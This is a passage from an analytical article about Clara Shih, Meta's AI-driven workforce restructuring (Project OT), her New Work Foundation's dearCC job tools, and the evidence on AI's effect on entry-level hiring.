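A few months later, Meta's leaders tried to apply a similar idea to the whole company. In the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, Paul (2026) traced the plan to a leadership retreat in Hawaii in January 2026. Meta called the plan Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. Agents would do much of the daily work, and smaller groups of employees would oversee them. An internal presentation that Gergely discussed showed teams of three to five people doing the work of ten to twenty. According to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, engineers, designers and product managers would increasingly become general-purpose "builders".

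Executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60 per cent. Some people would move to new units, and others would be laid off in May or November. Meta also planned to close unfilled positions and push out people it considered poor performers.

On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for further layoffs in November. Meta laid off 10 per cent of its employees the next day. By then staff were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents were not raising productivity as much as hoped.

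Zuckerberg acknowledged some of this to employees. He wrote in a memo that Meta had made mistakes in changing its workforce, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (2026). At a staff meeting on 2 July, he said that agents had progressed more slowly than he had expected, according to a recording cited in Paul and Rozen's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*.

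Paul's evidence is much broader than Shih's. It consists of scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The same article blamed the technology for Meta's decision to abandon the most aggressive part of the plan, but the evidence does not establish this. Engadget noted that Reuters had not found out why Zuckerberg dropped the second wave. Disappointing agents, angry employees and doubtful investors are all possible reasons.

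The disappointing productivity data are also hard to interpret because Meta was making many other changes at the same time. According to Gergely, Meta moved 20 to 30 per cent of engineers in some parts of the company to labelling data for AI training, and teams lost people who knew their systems well. Some teams shrank by 30 to 40 per cent and struggled with the work that remained. Agents might have done better in teams that had kept their experts. Agents have improved since the first half of 2026, so the episode is weak evidence about what they can do now.

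Both accounts can be right. Agents may let two people build a prototype in a day and still fail to replace half of a team that maintains an old, complicated product. Zuckerberg was also measuring the agents against a plan to cut many teams by more than half. They could fall well short of that target and still remove a lot of junior work.

Layoff counts would not include the jobs that Shih withdrew, because nobody had yet been hired to do them. Total headcount reflects more of the change. Meta had 66,775 employees at the end of September 2026, 15 per cent fewer than a year before (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The May layoffs affected about 8,000 people, and headcount fell by nearly 4,000 more because other departures outnumbered new hires. The figures do not show how many of those jobs were junior or how many Meta left unfilled because of AI.

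### Leaving Meta and joining HubSpot's board

Shih had stepped down before Project OT began. On 18 November 2025, almost exactly a year after Axios first reported on her group, Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Chief Revenue Officer Exits in Broad Leadership Reshuffle* (2025) reported that she was leaving and had decided to step back after a family bereavement. The article was mainly about John Hegeman, who was head of monetisation when he welcomed her to Meta and was now leaving to start a company.

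Her 2026 interviews focus on what she had seen agents do. In April, Angelo described her as an adviser to Meta who no longer ran Business AI. In August, Platformer wrote that she had left "this spring", when she started her nonprofit, and that she remained a senior advisor. The dates are consistent if she stopped running the group in the autumn and left Meta's staff in the spring, but no published account gives this sequence. The reason Bloomberg gave and the one in the later interviews could both be true.

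HubSpot appointed her to its board in the same month that Bloomberg reported her departure. The company sells CRM software, mostly to small and medium-sized businesses, and competes with Salesforce. Its biography of Shih lists her work on Meta's business AI first, then her senior posts at Salesforce, but gives no reason for choosing her. It still describes her as head of the Meta group. HubSpot sells AI agents that answer customers' questions, so Shih helps oversee one supplier of these agents while advising another.

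## The New Work Foundation and her views on AI and entry-level jobs (2026)

### The foundation and its tools

Shih started the New Work Foundation in spring 2026 with Nick Mehta, who had run the software company Gainsight for many years. Andrew Yang, a 2020 US presidential candidate, is its founding advisor, and Shih also calls him a co-founder. Its profile on a job board lists its base as Oakland, California, and its size as ten employees or fewer. The foundation is a registered charity and offers everything free under the name dearCC.

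Shih told Angelo that the children of friends and relatives, some of them Ivy League graduates, could not find work. She also cites what she had seen AI agents do at Meta the previous autumn, which probably strengthened a concern she already had. *As AI Changes Hiring, This New Nonprofit Wants to Help Gen Z* (Rumage, 2026) quotes an essay she wrote in February 2025, three months after she joined Meta, in which she compared AI's possible effect on jobs with the loss of American manufacturing work to China in the early 2000s.

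The first tools appeared in April. Field Report lists the careers that usually follow from a student's university subject, with the starting salary, yearly job openings, competition and AI risk for each. It rates this risk using a visualisation tool built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its entry on law showed 31,500 openings, low competition and a very high risk of automation. The risk rating indicates how much legal work AI might do, not how many lawyers firms will hire.

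JobClaw is an AI agent that searches for jobs. It asks five questions about a person's skills, interests and goals, does not require a CV, and filters vacancies by criteria such as salary, location and visa sponsorship. There is also a podcast in which Shih interviews someone senior in a field alongside a young person struggling to enter it.

Game Plan, new in August, lists steps toward the job a member wants. It places the member in a group of five peers with a mentor who has done that job. The group works through tasks such as rewriting a LinkedIn profile and approaching a hiring manager directly. Shih told Platformer that people did not want an AI mentor, though it would have been the tempting choice. In the foundation's survey, people who had been out of work for six months had begun to question their worth.

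Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The most powerful models sit behind subscriptions many young people can’t afford’*, dates dearCC's launch to October, although its website, podcast and first tools were running by May. The fuller platform, with its mentors and Slack community, may have started in October. The foundation says it has "engaged" tens of thousands of jobseekers since then, which could mean anything from a page visit to months of mentoring.

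On 7 December the foundation announced that members would each get $25 of credit for paid AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Members must live in the United States, be at least 18 and have graduated in 2022 or later. Vercel, a cloud company, donates the credit and gives access to more than a dozen models through one account. The credit is worth about as much as a month's subscription to one chatbot, but each use reduces it, so an agent working through many steps on an expensive model could use it up quickly. Members can ask for more, and the foundation has set no cap.

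### Autor's three cases

Shih takes her explanation of how AI affects jobs from David Autor, a labour economist at MIT. She told Platformer that his group had "basically proved" that the effect depends on how many of a job's tasks are automated and which ones. She then described three cases.

If AI takes over a large share of the tasks, it displaces workers and the job stops being a good one to enter. Shih's examples are translation and customer service. If it takes over routine tasks, workers move up to harder ones. She calls this "the happy case" and expects it for software engineers and radiologists. She thinks the Jevons paradox will help them, because when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may want so much more of it that the total amount of work grows. If AI takes over the expert tasks, newcomers can do the job, and they push down its pay. She said this happened to taxi drivers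 once anyone could follow GPS directions and drive for Uber.

The research behind this is *Expertise*, a 2025 article by Autor and Neil Thompson in the Journal of the European Economic Association. They compared 303 American occupations in 1980 and 2018, matching the tasks in old and new job descriptions to see which had been removed or added. They rated each task's expertise by how specialised its vocabulary was. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling pay and rising employment relative to the rest of the economy, while those that lost simpler tasks tended to have the opposite.

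Computers took over much of the basic work of bookkeeping and accounting clerks. The clerks' typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, but their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Shih's optimistic example leaves out this fall in employment. Autor and Thompson attribute the decline to a higher bar for entry, though they accept that demand for the clerks' work may have run out. Either way, a change that helped existing clerks could hurt people looking for a first job. Strong demand could outweigh this effect, as Shih expects in software, but the paper doesn't show that it will.

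Whether the automated tasks are routine is also the wrong way to separate these cases. Inventory clerks lost routine tasks too, but those tasks, such as working out prices, were the skilled part of their job, and they were left with counting and stacking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million while their hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. This is the same pattern as in Shih's taxi example, but it came from automating routine tasks.

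Her taxi example holds up fairly well. Employment of taxi drivers rose by 209 per cent between 2000 and 2018, according to lecture slides from MIT (2026). But Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the research, points out that regulation used to limit the number of vehicles for hire. So many drivers could enter the trade partly because Uber and its rivals got round those limits, so GPS was only one of the causes.

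"Basically proved" is too strong for a claim about AI. Autor and Thompson's data end in 2018, before companies used large language models, and show a pattern across past occupations. They apply the idea to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), where they write that nobody can predict exactly which occupations will thrive. Placing translators in one case and radiologists in another is Shih's judgement. Autor and Thompson also warn against retraining people merely because their jobs are "exposed" to AI, since some of those people may end up better paid. Field Report's risk rating could encourage such retraining.

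Their observation that the same task can be simple for one worker and expert work for another supports Shih's argument better than her three cases do. Basic coding is a chore for a senior engineer but the main skill of a junior one, so software that writes basic code can make the senior more valuable and leave the junior with little to offer.

### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who updated it in August. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared what happened to workers of different ages after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

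Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is now 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15 per cent below in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the records show no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap for young people arose because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms let more of them go, which fits Shih's account of taking down job advertisements at Meta.

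Shih told Platformer that interest rates and the wider economy had contributed to the job losses, but that enough studies had isolated those factors to show that "AI is directly responsible for a lot of this job loss". Her claim goes further than the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who say they do not estimate a causal effect.

Critics objected as soon as the first version came out in August 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Economists at Google, among others, pointed instead to interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. But the result barely changes after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, or after excluding technology firms and computing jobs. Remote work is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the apparent link with AI. The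 Stanford group followed their method as closely as it could with payroll data and still found a link.

Adjusting for education weakens the AI explanation the most. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Perhaps something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect.

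The payroll sample also contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, an estimate consistent with zero. The 19 per cent figure should therefore not be read as a national estimate.

There are still good reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening after interest rates stabilised and then fell. Young people's employment dropped most in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, and did not drop in the same way where they use it mainly as a helper. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, considers the evidence inconclusive,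 and most experts agree, according to Fain (2026) in *No-Regrets Bets*. That seems right about how much of the decline AI has caused, but it now seems unlikely that AI played no part.

The foundation's headline figure, that one in two recent American graduates is either unemployed or in a job that does not require a degree, is somewhat high. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 5.6 per cent the previous December. Of those in work, 42.5 per cent had jobs that don't typically need a degree. Together that comes to about 45 per cent, and plenty of graduates took such jobs long before ChatGPT.

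Broader research on office work gives Shih some support. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) described white-collar industries that had been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output grew, and named AI alongside corrections to pandemic overhiring. These industries produce more than 40 per cent of American GDP, so the losses matter well beyond technology companies. But industry-wide job losses don't show how entry-level workers fared or how much AI contributed.

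### Her forecasts

Shih predicts that about one in five corporate roles is "especially going to be challenged". She means jobs that involve preparing material for colleagues, such as slide decks, legal briefs or order forms. The colleague who deals with the customer or regulator, and who answers for the result, may find it quicker to ask an AI than to coordinate with several people. This is a plausible account of how such jobs could disappear, because much of the saving comes from avoiding the meetings and messages around a document. She gave no source for the one-in-five figure, and occupational statistics don't separate people who write for colleagues from those who write for customers.

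She also expects the damage to move up from people one or two years out of university to those three or four years out. Most of the latter would be about 25 or 26, on the boundary between two of the Stanford study's age groups. The table shows the percentage-point change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education |
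|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |

Only the figures for the youngest group are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the adjusted figure only barely is. In a second set of firms, the unadjusted gap for people aged 26 to 30 was 7.4 points and statistically significant, but it nearly disappeared after the adjustment. The damage may be spreading to older workers, as Shih expects, but the evidence so far is weak. Some spread is likely even if AI never replaces anyone older, because a firm that hires fewer 23-year-olds will later have fewer 27-year-olds.

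Shih's "hot take" is that there will be far more software engineers than anyone now predicts, and that they will take over legal, marketing and accounting work. She thinks computer science training teaches people to break work into reusable steps, which they need to do to set up and check agents. She admitted to being biased. dearCC's own data, however, place software developers among the occupations most vulnerable to AI, along with accountants and financial analysts. Students seem pessimistic too, since enrolment in software engineering fell by 8.1 per cent in the 2025–26 academic year.

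The forecast also fits badly with her argument in the same interview that a person needs enough experience in a subject to give the AI the right context and recognise a bad answer. A software engineer reviewing a contract lacks that experience, and lawyers also need a licence. Lawyers and accountants who learn to run agents seem at least as likely as engineers to end up doing the work.

Some executives doubt that companies should stop hiring juniors. In the Platformer interview, Casey Newton told Shih that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, had called replacing junior staff with AI one of the dumbest things he had ever heard. Garman sees great advantage in bringing young people into a company. Shih agreed only in part. She said a junior who hands a task to AI and passes back the answer adds nothing, so young people need enough practice to judge the AI's output.

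Garman may well be right about what is good for companies over ten years. But a manager under pressure to deliver this quarter, as Shih was, saves money now and can hope to hire experienced people other firms have trained. If enough firms do this, there will be fewer experienced people to hire.

### Her remedies

Shih advises students to first choose a subject they love, because she thinks the economy rewards deep expertise and people go deeper into what they enjoy. She says they should then learn to build agents, including how to give a model context and tools and how to test its results. She suggests making something small, such as an agent that contests parking tickets, and counting it a success when someone outside the family chooses to use it. When The Stanford Daily asked what students should do before graduating, she told them to use Anthropic's Claude Code to run agents in their personal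 lives. She also warned against letting AI do their thinking.

Employers do seem to want this. More than a third of entry-level jobs now require AI skills, almost three times the share six months earlier, according to a spring survey of employers that Lichtenberg cites. In a separate survey, half of graduating students said they were not building such skills. Applicants who have them should have an advantage, at least until most others do too.

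Shih doesn't think charities like hers can solve the problem alone. She told Platformer that government must act, perhaps by giving employers incentives, and that schools and universities must change too. When Newton mentioned wage insurance and basic income, Shih didn't endorse a particular policy, and she disagreed with her own adviser about one.

Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign on a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, which he presented as an answer to automation. Shih accepts that people need enough to live on first, but she objects that money "on its own" does not replace the autonomy, mastery and purpose people have found in work. Yang's supporters could answer that a guaranteed income would leave people freer to look for purpose where they liked, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

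Shih herself proposes local service as a source of purpose. In her home town of Arlington Heights, Illinois, a group called Connections to Care matches volunteers, many of them recent retirees, with people in their eighties and nineties who need lifts to the doctor or the grocery store. A delivery company could do some of this, but she finds it more meaningful when neighbours do it. Retirees can usually afford to volunteer, but a graduate with debts would need to be paid, and Shih has not said who would pay.

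### Who pays, and whether training can be enough

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI help fund the foundation, according to Lichtenberg, and members will spend their free credit on those companies' models. Vercel also benefits if people who learn on its service later build and run software there. The charity is therefore finding customers for its funders when it tells young people they will be "left behind" without AI agents. In a similar scheme, Anthropic pays for fellows to help charities use AI. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, quotes the complaint that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" about that scheme.

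Shih defends the credits by saying that free versions are not good enough to learn on and that many young people cannot afford the best models. She also wants people with moral objections to AI to get involved so they can help steer it, and says boycotting it helps neither them nor society. These are fair reasons to teach people about AI, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Members can compare several companies' models, which helps, but it would help more if the foundation published how many members find jobs compared with similar graduates who did not join, including any results showing that agent skills made little difference.

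The AI companies are also paying for larger efforts. Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation back RAISE US, a $500 million programme to help states and employers prepare workers, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). Work Shift, a news site about education and jobs, reported that The Economist had called on governments to tax technology companies to fund safety nets for workers. A tax would not depend on the companies' goodwill, and would give them less say over whether the money went on training or on income.

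Whether training is worth funding depends on why young people aren't being hired. Lipson, who advises RAISE US, distinguishes four possible reasons: they lack the skills, they and employers fail to find each other, there are too few junior jobs, or young workers cost too much for what they produce. dearCC aims to address the first two. Training could also help with the fourth if it made beginners productive enough to justify their salaries.

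Coaching does much less if the jobs have gone. Shih told Stanford students that every vacancy in her Meta group drew 10,000 applicants. Coaching can change which of them gets the job, which matters a great deal to that person, but the other 9,999 are still looking. Some of the advice also works only while few people follow it. Game Plan teaches members to avoid automated screening by writing directly to hiring managers, who will stop reading such messages if everyone sends them.

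Lipson's proposals for young people who lack the right skills include apprenticeships and payments to employers who train staff. Because these involve employers, they can create jobs for beginners as well as prepare beginners to fill them. Shih has called for such incentives in general terms. Her experience at Meta is a good argument for them, because even well-prepared candidates could not have applied for the entry-level job listings she took down.
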